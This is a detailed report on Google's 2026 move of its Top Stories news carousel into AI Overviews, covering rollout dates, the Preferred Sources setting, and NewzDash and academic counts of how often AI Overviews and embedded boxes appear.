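# Google's Top Stories boxes inside AI Overviews

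## The search page before the change

In mid-2026 Google began moving its Top Stories box, a row of links to recent news articles, into the AI-written summary that opens many of its results pages. Until then the box had appeared separately, either at the top of the page or below the summary. By July the new arrangement was live for people searching on phones in the United States, the search journalist Barry Schwartz reported in *Top Stories roll out in Google AI Overviews*. By then the tracking firm NewzDash was finding it on roughly one in six of the US and UK trending-news searches that showed a Top Stories box.

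### The parts of the page

Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* defines an AI Overview as an AI-generated snapshot with key information and links. A model from Google's Gemini family writes the text, drawing on web pages that Google's search systems retrieve, and the summary appears above the ordinary list of links. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports a median of eight cited links across 7,583 AI Overviews collected in the spring of 2026. Readers do not see all of those links at once. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a desktop page in 2025 highlighted at most three sources, and a phone might show none until the user tapped for more. AI Mode is a separate conversational search that answers at greater length.

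The Top Stories box is older than AI Overviews and contains no AI-written text. It shows a group of recent articles, each with its headline, image and outlet name, often in a row that users can swipe through. Google displays the box when its systems detect that a search is about news, chooses the articles automatically, and adds a link to further coverage. Publishers do not apply for a place because Google considers any outlet that follows its news content policies. In this report, a "separate box" is one that stands on its own among the results, and an "embedded box" is one inside an AI Overview.

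Google was already drawing some items from Google News into its main results before May 2007, when it formally began blending news, video, images and books into a single list. Search Engine Journal has compared that change with the present one. Publishers came to rely on the visitors that news in the main results brought them. Most of a news site's income, whether from advertising or new subscribers, starts with someone visiting the site. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) makes the same connection in its final *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which refers to the web traffic publishers need to monetise their content. Xu and colleagues found that at least half of the pages AI Overviews cited in their sample carried display advertising, which readers who stop at the summary never see.

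The CMA examined data from 13 news and press publishers for the January consultation version of its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) and found that Google supplied 37% of their online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined. That figure includes Discover, Google's feed of recommended articles on phones, which appears without a search. Press Gazette reported that Discover now sends as many readers as Search does to the 64 US publishers that the consultancy Define Media Group follows. The results page alone therefore accounts for less than 37%, possibly much less. In a study that MediaPost's *AI Winks At News* covered in March 2026, Define calls the Top Stories box the most valuable unpaid position a publisher can have in search.

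### Three layouts of a news search

A person who searches for something in the news may meet any of three arrangements.

In the **news-first layout**, the separate Top Stories box is at the top of the page, ordinary results follow, and there is no AI Overview. Google (2021) described the Top Stories carousel as often appearing at the top of the results for a timely topic, such as a recent sports game. A search for "iran war" still produced this layout in March 2026. MediaPost quoted Define as finding a large image card and headline that encouraged clicks, and no AI Overview. Searchers have to open an article to learn more about what happened than is in the headlines.

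In the **summary-first layout**, the AI Overview is at the top of the page and the separate Top Stories box is below it. TechIssuesToday described screenshots of this layout from two searches in the same month, "Gerrit Cole returns", about a baseball pitcher, and "Uber Rivian", about two companies. In *The NewzDash 2025 Study*, NewzDash founder John Shehata (2025) found that when AI Overviews appeared on news searches in 2025, the box was usually halfway down the page, near the bottom, or missing.

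In the **embedded layout**, the AI Overview again opens the page, but the news articles are part of it. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* gives the example of a question about Super El Niños, which brings up a little context and then a prominent row of links. In *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries*, Charlotte Tobitt (2026) searched for "Burnham social care" and got the same layout on the first attempt. The AI Overview gave one introductory sentence, followed by articles from the BBC, the Guardian and Caring Times. In both examples the AI's text comes first but is short, so the articles are visible without scrolling.

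The embedded box replaces the separate one. Shehata (2026), in *Top Stories in AI Overviews*, reports that Google showed the carousel in one position or the other on the pages NewzDash tracked, never in both. Tobitt describes the change the same way, as does Search Engine Journal's *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot*, but both draw on NewzDash's tracking, so the three sources amount to one observation. NewzDash observed this pattern only on the pages it tracked, and Google could depart from it.

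Google moved the Top Stories box into the AI Overview instead of adding a second one, so some of the people who click an article in the embedded box would have clicked the same article in the separate box. A publisher's gain is the difference between the clicks it gets from the embedded box and the clicks it would have gotten from the separate one. A high count of clicks from embedded boxes would not by itself show that publishers were better off.

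### How AI Overviews reached the news

For about two years, Google told publishers that AI Overviews would mostly avoid their core business. The company opened the feature to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and within weeks it was explaining some embarrassing answers, including a suggestion to use glue to keep cheese on pizza. In that explanation, titled *AI Overviews*, Google said it aimed not to show the summaries for "hard news topics, where freshness and factuality are important". Hard news is timely reporting on serious events such as elections, wars and crimes.

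Some specialists thought the protection was part of how the search engine worked. According to Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024), Barry Adams, a search consultant to publishers, argued that month that AI Overviews were "mutually exclusive" with the ranking function Google uses when it judges that a searcher wants new information. If he was right, AI Overviews posed little threat to publishers of fresh news.

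Google repeated the assurance a year later, in May 2025, when Jaffer Zaidi, its vice president of news partnerships, told the World News Media Congress in Krakow that AI Overviews were "purposefully not triggered for hard news queries". At the same event, Adams called publishers who relied on Top Stories traffic "safe for now – safe-ish", as Tobitt reported in *Google AI Overviews leads to dramatic reduction in clickthroughs for Mail Online*. Carly Steven, who runs search strategy at the Mail, told the congress that the idea of news being immune from AI would only last so long.

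Counts from that period broadly support Zaidi's account. In June 2025 Shehata found AI Overviews on 3.47% of trending-news searches in the US, and on under 1% of those about national or world news. They tended to appear six to nine hours after an event, once interest had faded, which left publishers the hours when most people were searching. In one case, a basketball game between the Pacers and the Knicks began at 8 pm, searches peaked at about 10 pm, and the AI Overview appeared between 2 and 3 am, often in place of the Top Stories box.

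There were exceptions even then. Researchers at Australia's ADM+S Centre examined more than 17,000 results pages from searches about political issues, elections and politicians between April and June 2025, and concluded that Google's practice was more complicated than its statement about news suggested. This is limited evidence against Zaidi, since someone searching for a political issue may not be looking for today's news.

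By March 2026, the exceptions included breaking stories. On March 20, the search consultant Glenn Gabe published the Gerrit Cole and Rivian screenshots in Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories* (2026). Gabe had several times noticed the summaries above the Top Stories box on breaking news, and he compared them with Zaidi's assurance from the previous May. The two screenshots show that this happened, but not how often. Five days later, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026) reported figures from NewzDash. AI Overviews now appeared on about 14% of searches for national news and 17% for world news, but still only 5.4% for breaking news and major headlines.

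Xu and colleagues, who have no product to sell to publishers, got results of the same order. They ran 55,393 trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, each in a fresh browser with no history, and found an AI Overview on 13.7% of them. The rate was 7.5% for politics and 9.6% for law and government. More than half of the searches concerned sport, so these two categories are a better guide to hard news than the overall figure. The daily rate could also rise sharply around a big public event, reaching 32% on 2 April, the day of the Artemis II launch.

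Just before the change, Google still usually showed the news-first layout for breaking stories, while the summary-first layout, once rare, had come to appear regularly for other kinds of news.

### The starting point for comparison

Whether the embedded box helps a publisher depends on which page the searcher would otherwise have seen.

Compared with the summary-first layout, the change moves articles up the page, with their pictures and outlet names, and probably brings them more clicks. Readers don't have to scroll past a long AI answer to find them. Shehata limits his expectation of a stronger opportunity for clicks to this comparison. NewzDash has no figures comparing click-through rates (clicks divided by the number of times a link is shown) for the two positions.

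The case for the change is much harder to make when the comparison is with the news-first layout, where the box already led the page with no AI-written text above it. Embedding the box puts at least a sentence of summary before the articles, which is enough for someone who only wanted to know who won. Chapekis and colleagues studied browsing records from March 2025 and found some reason for worry. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, against 15% without one. But those AI Overviews had no Top Stories box inside them, and the researchers do not claim that the summaries caused the whole difference. A box near the top of an AI Overview may well get more clicks than the links on those older pages did, but it could still get fewer than a box with nothing above it.

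In 2025, Shehata also found pages that had an AI Overview but no Top Stories box. On such pages, an embedded box would be an addition, with no existing box to move or replace. Google has said the new carousel will make timely articles visible on a wider range of searches, which suggests that some cases are of this kind. They can't be counted from NewzDash's share, which covers only where the box appears on pages that have one.

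Nobody outside Google can see the page a searcher would have got without the change, but NewzDash's counts suggest that some would have had no AI Overview. In March, AI Overviews appeared on 5.4% of searches for breaking news and major headlines. In July, in roughly the same category, embedded boxes alone made up 11% of Top Stories boxes in the US and 16% in the UK. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of all tracked searches and the second a share of those with a Top Stories box. But unless fewer than half of these searches show a Top Stories box, AI Overviews must have spread in those four months to breaking-news searches that previously had none. Tobitt also takes the embedded box as a sign that Google is using AI Overviews more for breaking news. If this is right, some publishers have gone from a box at the top of the page to one under an AI-written introduction,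 and the effect on them should be measured against the earlier news-first layout.

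## What Google announced and when it appeared

Google announced the embedded box on 27 May 2026, about a month before the first reported sighting, in a blog post by Duncan Osborn, a product manager for Google Search. Osborn first described Preferred Sources, a setting that lets people choose outlets they want to see more often. He then wrote that for some questions about a developing topic, people would "start seeing a prominent carousel". He reasoned that people making such searches often want to read an article or post, but that some initial context and a range of options help them decide which one.

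Search Engine Roundtable and NewzDash identified the new carousel as the Top Stories box after seeing it on results pages, though Osborn did not call it that. Google has published rules for Top Stories but has never said whether all of them apply to the box in its new position.

### From the first sightings to the worldwide release

The search consultant Lily Ray was the first to spot the box, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Begins Rollout Of Top Stories Carousel In AI Overviews* (2026), published on 29 June. Barry Schwartz, who runs that site, could reproduce it in only one of his browser sessions. His screenshot showed articles from the New York Times and Yahoo but no Preferred Sources labels. He saw the box again on 16 July. The next day, Google confirmed that the feature was fully live for people searching on phones in the United States.

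Some accounts date the change to June and others to July because Google was showing the box to some people in June and had finished the release for US phones by 17 July. "Fully live" meant that every mobile user in the country could get the box, but Schwartz noted that it still appeared only for some searches.

The British release is harder to date. Google's July confirmation covered only the United States, with other places to follow. But NewzDash checked results in more than 40 countries over the 30 days to 28 July and found embedded boxes in both the US and the UK, and nowhere else. On 30 July Tobitt got a box in Britain for both searches she described, the second of which was "funeral director sentencing". British searchers were evidently seeing the box within days of the US confirmation, and perhaps before it.

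The carousel reached AI Mode later than AI Overviews. Google had announced it for both in May, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode & AI Overviews Add Preferred Sources & New Carousel* (2026) reported at the time. On 26 August, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Also Gains Link Carousels For Developing Topics* (2026) carried a post by Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Google Search, saying that link carousels for developing topics were live in AI Mode too.

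On 15 October Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, announced that news carousels would be available worldwide for timely topics. Search Engine Roundtable reproduced his post, which contained several other changes to AI Overviews and AI Mode:

- more links within the sentences of an AI answer
- a section at the top for the one or two links a person needs to finish a task or find an exact fact
- image thumbnails for the related articles under the heading "Dive Deeper"
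- clickable names of publishers and creators in video results

Fox described all of these as "new and upcoming", so 15 October is the announcement date and may not be when the box went live in any particular country. The delay with AI Mode is a reason not to treat the two dates as the same. Anyone comparing a publisher's traffic before and after the change needs to know when that publisher's readers began to see the box, and Google has not given that date for countries outside the US.

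### Inside the AI Overview or below it

*Google boosts news and link visibility in AI mode*, a report on the October announcement by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, places the cards "directly below AI Overviews". Taken literally, that would mean a separate box under the summary, as in the older summary-first layout.

Google's own descriptions suggest that the Top Stories boxes are inside AI Overviews. The caption to its Super El Niño picture presents the context and the carousel as two parts of one AI response, and Fox listed news carousels among his updates to AI Overviews and AI Mode. NewzDash also counts the two positions separately. AFP most likely used "AI Overview" to mean only the written text. On the page Tobitt saw, the articles came under a single AI-written sentence, so they were below the text but still inside the AI Overview.

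The wording matters because the AI exclusion setting removes a publisher's links from AI features but does not affect the rest of the results page. The setting probably covers a box inside the AI Overview, but it would not cover one below it.

AFP also reported that the carousel could draw on social media posts and forums. It may have conflated this carousel with a second, similar one for that material, which Google described in May using the example of a search about a sea lion named Chonkers.

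### How an article qualifies

To be eligible for the separate Top Stories box, publishers need only comply with Google's news policies and produce high-quality content, though eligibility doesn't guarantee that they will appear there. Google also used to have a technical condition that favored pages built in AMP, a pared-down format that loads quickly on phones. When it was preparing to open the carousel to other pages, Google told publishers, in answers quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, that compliance with the news policies would be the only requirement. A page that scored badly on "page experience", which covers matters such as loading speed, would still be eligible, but page experience would be one of the factors that decide which eligible articles people actually see.

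Links in AI Overviews have their own conditions. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* sets out the documentation Google published in November 2026. Google must have indexed the page and be able to show a text snippet from it, and the publisher must not have taken the site out of AI features in Search Console. Google's systems then work through several steps:

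1. They take the ranked results for the search, check that these are relevant, and pass snippets from them to the AI model.
2. The model may run related searches to cover other parts of the question.
3. It writes an answer from what it has found and links to pages that support the answer.
4. The systems decide which of those links to display, weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources.

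Google has not explained whether the Top Stories system or the AI Overview's own link selection fills the embedded box. If the Top Stories system picks the articles, outlets that do well in the separate box should do about as well in the embedded one. If the AI Overview's link selection plays a part, the mix of outlets could change, and an article might need to support something in the AI-written text to be included. The first possibility is more plausible because the known examples have short introductions, and a single sentence contains very little for a row of articles to support, but this is an inference from a handful of pages.

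### What Preferred Sources changes

Readers have some influence over the box through Preferred Sources. Google launched the setting in the United States and India in August 2025, as Osborn announced in *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search* (2025), and extended it to all supported languages the following April. A user taps a star icon next to Top Stories and picks outlets, which then appear there more often and with a label. The box still includes other outlets, as BGR's *How To Enable Preferred News Sources In Google Search* pointed out when the feature was new.

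The setting seems to have become stronger in AI features over time. In May Google promised to label links from preferred outlets, and in August Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands Personalization Across Search, Discover & News* still described the effect in AI features as a badge. Google now states in its documentation that a chosen site is more likely to appear as a supporting link in AI Overviews and AI Mode, provided that the publisher keeps the site in those features. It is unclear whether the same is true of articles in an embedded box. In both May and October Google promised only that the carousel would highlight preferred outlets, which could mean just a label.

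The setting applies to whole domains and subdomains, so a reader who cares only about a newspaper's football coverage cannot choose it separately if it is in a folder of the newspaper's main site.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Favorites Combines Preferred Sources & Follow* reported that Google merged Preferred Sources with the follow button in Discover at the start of December 2026 and named the result Favorites. Search Engine Journal's *Google Merges Preferred Sources & Discover Follows Into Favorites* reported that earlier choices carry over automatically, so outlets someone already followed in Discover will now also count as their choices in Top Stories and AI features.

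Google's usage figures show fast growth:

- Users had picked nearly 90,000 different sources by December 2025, according to Google's *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*.
- The number had passed 200,000 by the end of April 2026 and 345,000 by late May.
- It had passed 600,000 by 20 August, according to Loew (2026), in *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News*.

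Fox added in October that the number of people who had used the setting had grown sevenfold since the start of the year. Part of that growth must come from the April extension to more languages. Google has not said how many people have used the setting, and the count of sources doesn't help, because a local blog with one reader presumably adds as much to it as the BBC. Without the number of users, nobody outside Google can tell whether the labels affect a large or very small share of news searches.

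### Does the label double the clicks?

Google says people are twice as likely to click on an outlet they have chosen as a Preferred Source, though this claim has appeared in three versions with slightly different meanings. A publisher could read it as a promise that its clicks from readers will double if it persuades them to choose it.

In December 2025 Google wrote that when someone picks a source, "they click to that site twice as much on average", which describes a number of clicks. In April Google wrote in *Preferred Sources is now available in all languages* (2026) that readers are twice as likely to click on a site "after marking" it as preferred, which suggests a comparison of the same readers before and after their choice. By May Google said simply that people are twice as likely to click through to a preferred source. That claim would also be true if Google had compared chosen outlets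 with all the others, in which case it might show only that people click on outlets they already like, since those are the outlets they choose.

The April version is better evidence because a reader's long-standing liking for an outlet exists both before and after the choice. But people may choose an outlet just when their interest in it is rising, for instance because they have subscribed or are following a story it broke, in which case they would have clicked more anyway.

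An outlet may also get more clicks because Google shows it more often. Suppose a reader sees a newspaper in ten Top Stories boxes a month and clicks once. After the reader chooses the newspaper, Google shows it in twenty boxes and the reader clicks twice. The clicks have doubled, but the click-through rate is still 10% and the label has had no effect. The extra click is worth just as much to the newspaper, but it came from Google showing the newspaper more often, so labels might achieve much less where Google doesn't also do this.

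Google could test whether the label itself increases clicks by hiding it from a random half of the people who have chosen an outlet, while showing the outlet equally often to both halves. It has published no such test, and no sample size or starting rate for its "twice as likely" figure. Google was already using the figure in December, before the embedded box existed, when Preferred Sources worked only in the older Top Stories box. It repeated the figure in May, on the day it announced labels for AI features. The figure probably reflects some real gain from being chosen in the older box, though the cause is unknown, and it is not evidence about the embedded box.

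### AI Overviews that open in full

While Google was adding news links to its AI answers, it also began showing some of those answers in full. An AI Overview normally shows its opening lines and a "Show more" button. In late August the search specialist Chris Long noticed that some now opened fully without a tap and included a box for follow-up questions, which pushed the ordinary results far down the page. Google confirmed the change to Search Engine Roundtable, which reported it in *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* (2026). Google said AI Overviews may expand for topics where its systems judge this most useful. If a person has already begun scrolling, Google cancels the expansion so that they don't lose their place.

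Google supported the change with its own research, in which people found Search more helpful and did more "follow-up exploration". Google did not say whether they visited more websites, and exploration would also include follow-up questions typed into Google itself.

The change may have little to do with news so far. Long's example was a search for the word "algorithmic", and Android Authority got the expanded version by asking for definitions on a desktop computer. In *Google is making AI Overviews even bigger on some search queries*, Schoon also found that it happened consistently with definitions. The search consultant Glenn Gabe posted two examples, which Search Engine Roundtable listed on 31 August. Both were "your money or your life" searches, the trade's term for searches on subjects such as health and finance where a bad answer can do harm. None of these reports describes an expanded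 AI Overview on a breaking story, or one containing a Top Stories box.

If Google extended the practice to news, the effect would depend on where the Top Stories box appeared. A separate box under the AI Overview would move further down the page, while a box embedded directly after the opening sentence would stay in place, with the extra text below it. Publishers would then depend more on the embedded box, because the separate one would be harder to reach.

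Links within the text of AI Overviews have meanwhile been moving down. In November, Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026) reported new data showing that the first such link appeared in the first third of the answer about 50% of the time, down from more than 75% a few months earlier. This fits badly with Google's October announcement that links would be more prominent, although some of the fall may have come before the announcement. The data also don't cover the news carousel, which could be gaining prominence while the links in the text lose it.

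### What Google has not disclosed

Google has never explained what triggers an embedded box. It has referred to "some searches", "a developing topic" and "timely topics", which are too vague for a publisher to predict the layout for a given story. The closest it comes to a rule is in the November documentation, where it says it designs its systems to withhold an AI response when reliable consensus is lacking, for example on breaking news with limited coverage. An embedded box requires an AI Overview, so people searching in the first minutes after an event should still get the news-first layout. Google does not say how much coverage ends that period, or why the news box appears inside some AI Overviews but below others, further down the page. Shehata suggests that the searcher's intent, the freshness of the story, the available sources and the sensitivity of the subject may all matter, but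 he treats these as guesses.

The click-through rate of the embedded box is also unknown outside Google. When Search Engine Roundtable asked for click data in October, Google replied that it would introduce additional metrics over time. It added some on 1 December, when Search Console began showing site owners their clicks from AI features, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*. But the new report combines AI Overviews with AI Mode and gives no positions on the page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, so a publisher cannot identify clicks from an embedded box. Google runs live tests before major changes to the models behind its AI features, and if it did the same for this layout, it already knows how the two positions compare.

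Google has not published the share of searches that bring up an embedded box, for any country or any kind of news. The available figures come from outside firms that run large numbers of searches and record what Google returns.

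## How often the box sits inside the AI answer, and whose articles it shows

NewzDash appears to have published the only count of embedded boxes. On 28 July 2026, Shehata reported that 15.5% of US trending-news searches with a Top Stories box had it inside the AI Overview, as did 17.46% of UK ones. According to Tobitt, the data included more than 17 million Top Stories from the previous 30 days. NewzDash checked more than 40 countries and found embedded boxes only in the US and UK, but that was before Google announced the worldwide release.

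NewzDash sells visibility tracking to news publishers, as Search Engine Journal pointed out, and a new layout gives them a reason to buy it. Shehata's write-up omits the sample size, the number of searches and the dates. Tobitt supplied the dates and the total of 17 million, but the number of US and UK searches, the mix of phones and desktop computers, and the rules for sorting searches into categories are still unknown. The firm's commercial interest doesn't make its count wrong, and Search Engine Roundtable and Tobitt both saw the layout themselves. But the percentages come only from NewzDash, and no outside researcher has repeated the work.

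### Differences between kinds of news

The table below puts NewzDash's July figures next to its March figures for AI Overviews of any kind, which Search Engine Roundtable published. The two July columns show shares of searches that showed a Top Stories box. The March column shows shares of all searches NewzDash tracked in each category, with or without a box.

| Kind of news | US boxes embedded, July | UK boxes embedded, July | Searches with an AI Overview, March |
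|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 35.05% | 31.52% | 24.19% |
| World | 31.79% | 18.90% | 16.86% |
| National | 20.82% | 16.07% | 14.40% |
| Technology | 18.25% | 11.09% | 38.23% |
| Business | 17.54% | 17.30% | 36.58% |
| Sports | 16.45% | 21.05% | 21.51% |
| Breaking news and major headlines | 11.19% | 15.91% | 5.38% |
| Health | 1.52% | 0.00% | 60.51% |
| Science | 1.09% | no figure | no figure |
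| All categories | 15.5% | 17.46% | no figure |

How much the change affects a publisher depends heavily on what it covers. Suppose two US sites, one covering celebrities and the other health, each appear in 1,000 Top Stories boxes a month on searches like the ones NewzDash tracks. About 350 of the celebrity site's appearances would be inside AI Overviews, compared with about 15 of the health site's.

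In March, health had by far the highest rate of AI Overviews, at about 60% of searches, but in July almost none of its Top Stories boxes were inside one. Unless Google removed most AI Overviews from health news in those four months, people who got one on a health-news search nearly always found the Top Stories box below it, or no box at all. Health publishers were therefore still losing the top of the page to AI-written text without getting the more prominent box.

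Google has said the carousel is for developing topics, which may explain part of this. Many searches counted as health news are for lasting information, such as the symptoms of a virus that is going around. Google may also be more cautious about medical subjects. NewzDash's data can't separate these explanations, and Shehata says more data over time is needed to draw conclusions about the cause.

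World news showed the opposite pattern. If slightly more than half of US world-news searches show a Top Stories box, then boxes embedded in AI Overviews were more common on world-news searches in July than all AI Overviews were in March. Like the rise in breaking news, this suggests that Google was adding AI Overviews to news searches while moving the box into them.

### What the 17 million measures

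The total of 17 million is much larger than the number of different searches. In 2025 Shehata wrote that NewzDash checked trending-news searches every 15 minutes. If it still did so in July, a search that trended all day could appear in the data 96 times. Over 30 days, that makes 2,880 checks, with an average of about 5,900 Top Stories per check, or roughly 150 per country if spread evenly over 40 countries. NewzDash probably tracks more in large markets. If "Top Stories" means individual articles, the number of boxes would be several times smaller than 17 million.

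With a sample of this size, random error is a minor concern for the two national figures. The bigger problem is that repeated checks measure how long a layout stays on the page, which can differ a lot from how many people see it. If a story breaks at noon, for example, Google might show a separate box for the first eight hours, when 80% of the searches for it happen, and an embedded box for the next 16, as interest fades. NewzDash's checks would find the embedded box two-thirds of the time, but it would appear in only one search in five. Shehata doesn't describe any adjustment for the number of people searching.

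This could matter because, in 2025, AI Overviews on news searches tended to appear hours after an event. If embedded boxes follow the same pattern, fewer than 15.5% of actual US searchers got one.

The choice of dates, by contrast, probably makes the 15.5% average too low. Google confirmed that the US release on phones was complete on 17 July, more than halfway through NewzDash's 30 days. If, to use an invented figure, 8% of US boxes were embedded before that date, the rate afterwards must have been about 27% to produce that average. If the rate rose at all during July, the average would understate the rate at the end of the month.

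Tobitt's test searches are weak evidence of a higher rate. Both searches she described produced an embedded box. The chance of both doing so would be about 3% if they were typical of the searches NewzDash tracked in the UK. But two searches are a very small sample, and she may have tried others in between.

### The share of all news searches

NewzDash's percentages cover only trending-news searches on which Google showed a Top Stories box, so they don't show that Google puts the box inside the AI Overview on "up to one-fifth of news searches". Search Engine Journal's *What Top Stories Inside AI Overviews Means For Publishers And Brands* (2026) omits this condition in the line under its headline, which gives the figure as 15.5% of US trending-news queries, but correctly includes it in the body of the article.

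The share of all trending-news searches with an embedded box equals the share that show a Top Stories box anywhere, multiplied by the share of those boxes that are embedded. NewzDash has published only the second number. If 60% of US trending-news searches show a box, then 9.3% have an embedded one (0.60 × 15.5%). The same assumption gives 10.5% for the UK. If 90% of searches show a box, the figures are about 14% for the US and 16% for the UK. If 30% do, both are about 5%.

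Even if every trending-news search in July had shown a Top Stories box, the box would have been inside an AI Overview on 15.5% of searches in the US and 17.46% in the UK, so "up to one-fifth" is too high as an average for either country. It may be too low for US entertainment searches, since more than a fifth of them would have had an embedded box if at least 57% showed a Top Stories box.

NewzDash tracked trending searches, but people also search for news that may not be trending, such as a newspaper's name, an article they read last month, or the background to a long dispute. No firm has published how often Top Stories boxes appear inside AI Overviews for these searches.

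A US publisher estimating what share of its Top Stories appearances has moved into AI Overviews can start from 15.5% and adjust for the topics it covers. Measuring how much Google has changed news search as a whole requires the smaller figure, which nobody can calculate exactly without knowing how often the box appears.

### Why the US average is below most of its categories

Six of the nine US categories have a rate above the 15.5% average, which can happen when some categories contain many more searches than others. Counting each category equally would give an average of 17.1%. NewzDash's average is lower, so categories with low rates, or with rates only slightly above 15.5%, contribute a large part of the data.

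Sports and breaking news are the most likely candidates. More than half of the trending searches that Xu and colleagues collected in the spring were about sport, and NewzDash's July data included the last three weeks of the men's football World Cup. NewzDash hasn't published each category's share of the boxes. If half of the US boxes were on sports searches, at 16.45%, and a third were on searches for breaking news and major headlines, at 11.19%, the remaining sixth would need an average rate of about 21% to bring the total to 15.5%. A mixture of entertainment, world news and the other categories could easily reach that. This example assumes that each search belongs to only one category.

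The UK has a higher overall rate than the US, but of the eight categories with figures for both countries, its rate is higher only in sports and in breaking news and major headlines, and lower in the other six. Its higher overall rate therefore comes from those two categories, a different mix of searches, or both. It doesn't mean that a British publisher of world or technology news is more affected than an American one.

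### An independent count of AI Overviews

University researchers have not yet counted the embedded boxes, but a March and April audit by Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis independently measured how often AI Overviews appear for topical searches. Each day, their software collected trending searches in 19 Google Trends categories, ran them from a server in Northern Virginia, and recorded each AI Overview, the pages it cited and the other links on the first page of results. The browser identified itself as Chrome on a Mac, so the results describe desktop pages, not the phone pages where Google first released the embedded box.

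AI Overviews appeared in 13.7% of all 55,393 searches, and in 16% when the researchers counted repeated searches only once. The university's summary, WashU (2026), opens with the figure of "13.7% of searches" and mentions further down that the searches were on trending topics. This qualification matters as much here as it does for NewzDash, because trending searches are a small and unusual part of all Google searches.

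AI Overviews appeared on 64.7% of searches that began with a question word and on 9.5% of the rest. They appeared on 84% of searches starting with "how", compared with 48% of those starting with "who". Among searches that weren't questions, the rate was 3.4% for those with two words and 38.7% for those with six or more.

News searches are often short, which helps explain the low average. Two-word searches, the usual length of a person's name, made up 41% of the sample. Searching for the name of a politician who has just resigned will probably not produce an AI Overview, but asking why the politician resigned probably will. If these patterns still hold, most embedded boxes will appear on questions and longer searches.

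The rate also varied by search subject, from 46.1% for hobbies and leisure and 39.9% for science down to 7.5% for politics. Xu and colleagues attribute this variation to undisclosed editorial choices. Google has said publicly that it is careful with sensitive topics, which fits the low rate for politics. But the rate for health, another sensitive subject, was 26.6%, so Google evidently doesn't treat all such subjects alike.

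NewzDash's March rates are higher in each of the five categories that both counts cover:

- Health: 60.5% in NewzDash's data and 26.6% in the audit
- Technology: 38.2% and 18.5%
- Business: 36.6% and 26.2%
- Entertainment: 24.2% and 16.3%
- Sports: 21.5% and 9.8%

Part of the gap may come from timing. The researchers collected trending searches once a day, whereas a firm that checks every 15 minutes will also catch AI Overviews that appear after interest in a story has peaked. The two lists of searches also differed, and the audit included only 278 health searches. Even so, two counts of topical searches made at about the same time differed by a factor of up to 2.3, which is a good reason not to treat NewzDash's 15.5% as precise to a decimal place.

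Xu and colleagues also divided the AI Overviews into 98,020 factual claims and had an AI model check each one against the cited pages. The pages supported about 89% of the claims. Another 7% did not appear in any cited page the researchers could read, and 4% conflicted with at least one. For politics, the supported share was almost 94%. The researchers treat 11% as an upper limit on unsupported claims, because they couldn't read cited social media posts and videos, and some pages had changed before the researchers collected them.

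Those AI Overviews averaged about 13 claims each. A one-sentence introduction above a row of articles, like the one Tobitt saw, has room for one or two. Shorter text gives Google fewer chances to make an error, though nobody has yet measured the accuracy of these introductions.

### Why other firms report 47% to over 80%

Other estimates of how often AI Overviews appear are much higher. In July, Tobitt cited an estimate by the search-data firm Semrush that 47% of all Google results pages had one. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gave about 48% from Semrush and 43% from its competitor Similarweb. By October the same site put the share above 80%. These figures and the audit's 13.7% can all be correct, because the firms looked at different searches, under different conditions and in different months.

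The choice of searches probably accounts for most of the gap. The tracking firm Advanced Web Ranking found AI Overviews on 49.4% of non-personalized US results in March, according to Xponent21's *Google AI Overviews Surpass 70% of Searches* (2026). The university audit began the same month and also used a browser with no history, but its rate was less than a third as high. Timing and personalization therefore can't explain the difference.

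Commercial firms usually work from large databases of keywords, the words and phrases that people search for. Semrush, for example, used more than 600,000 keywords from its US desktop database for one study. Such databases tend to contain many product searches and questions whose answers rarely change, which often bring up AI Overviews. Semrush's *AI Overviews have nearly doubled across five commercial search modifiers* reported that AI Overviews appeared for 88% of the commercial keywords it tracked, up from 46%. Trending searches include far more names of people and teams, which bring up AI Overviews less often.

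A database also usually counts every keyword once, however many people search for it, which raises the reported rate if popular searches are less likely to have an AI Overview. Deda (2026), in *AI Overviews Appear on 82.5% of US Brand Searches [Study]*, found this pattern for brand names, with a rate of 85.2% for names with fewer than 50,000 US searches and 63.3% for those with over a million. In an extreme case, a tracker might follow one keyword with a million searches and no AI Overview, and nine keywords with 10,000 searches each that all have one. It would report a rate of 90%, but only 8% of searches would have shown an AI Overview.

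In early July, Advanced Web Ranking found AI Overviews on 70.5% of personalized US results and 56.4% of non-personalized ones. The university audit used non-personalized results, so it may have found fewer AI Overviews than an ordinary user sees.

A single check can also be misleading. Deda looked up 1,000 US brand names three times each, and for 11.4% of them, an AI Overview appeared in some checks but not others. News results may be even less stable, since the articles available to Google change by the hour.

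AI Overviews became much more common after the university audit ended. Search Engine Journal's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* described weekly checks by the search-data firm Ahrefs on the names of 100 global brands. On 1 July, five of the 98 usable results had an AI Overview. By 30 September, 63 of the 100 did, with the sharpest rise in September. In a much larger collection of US desktop search pages from that month, Ahrefs found AI Overviews on 78.3% of keywords without a brand name.

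The results of those brand checks also depended a lot on which brands were checked. Ahrefs found 63 AI Overviews for 100 brands, and on the same day the search specialist Chris Long found 93 for 100 enterprise brands.

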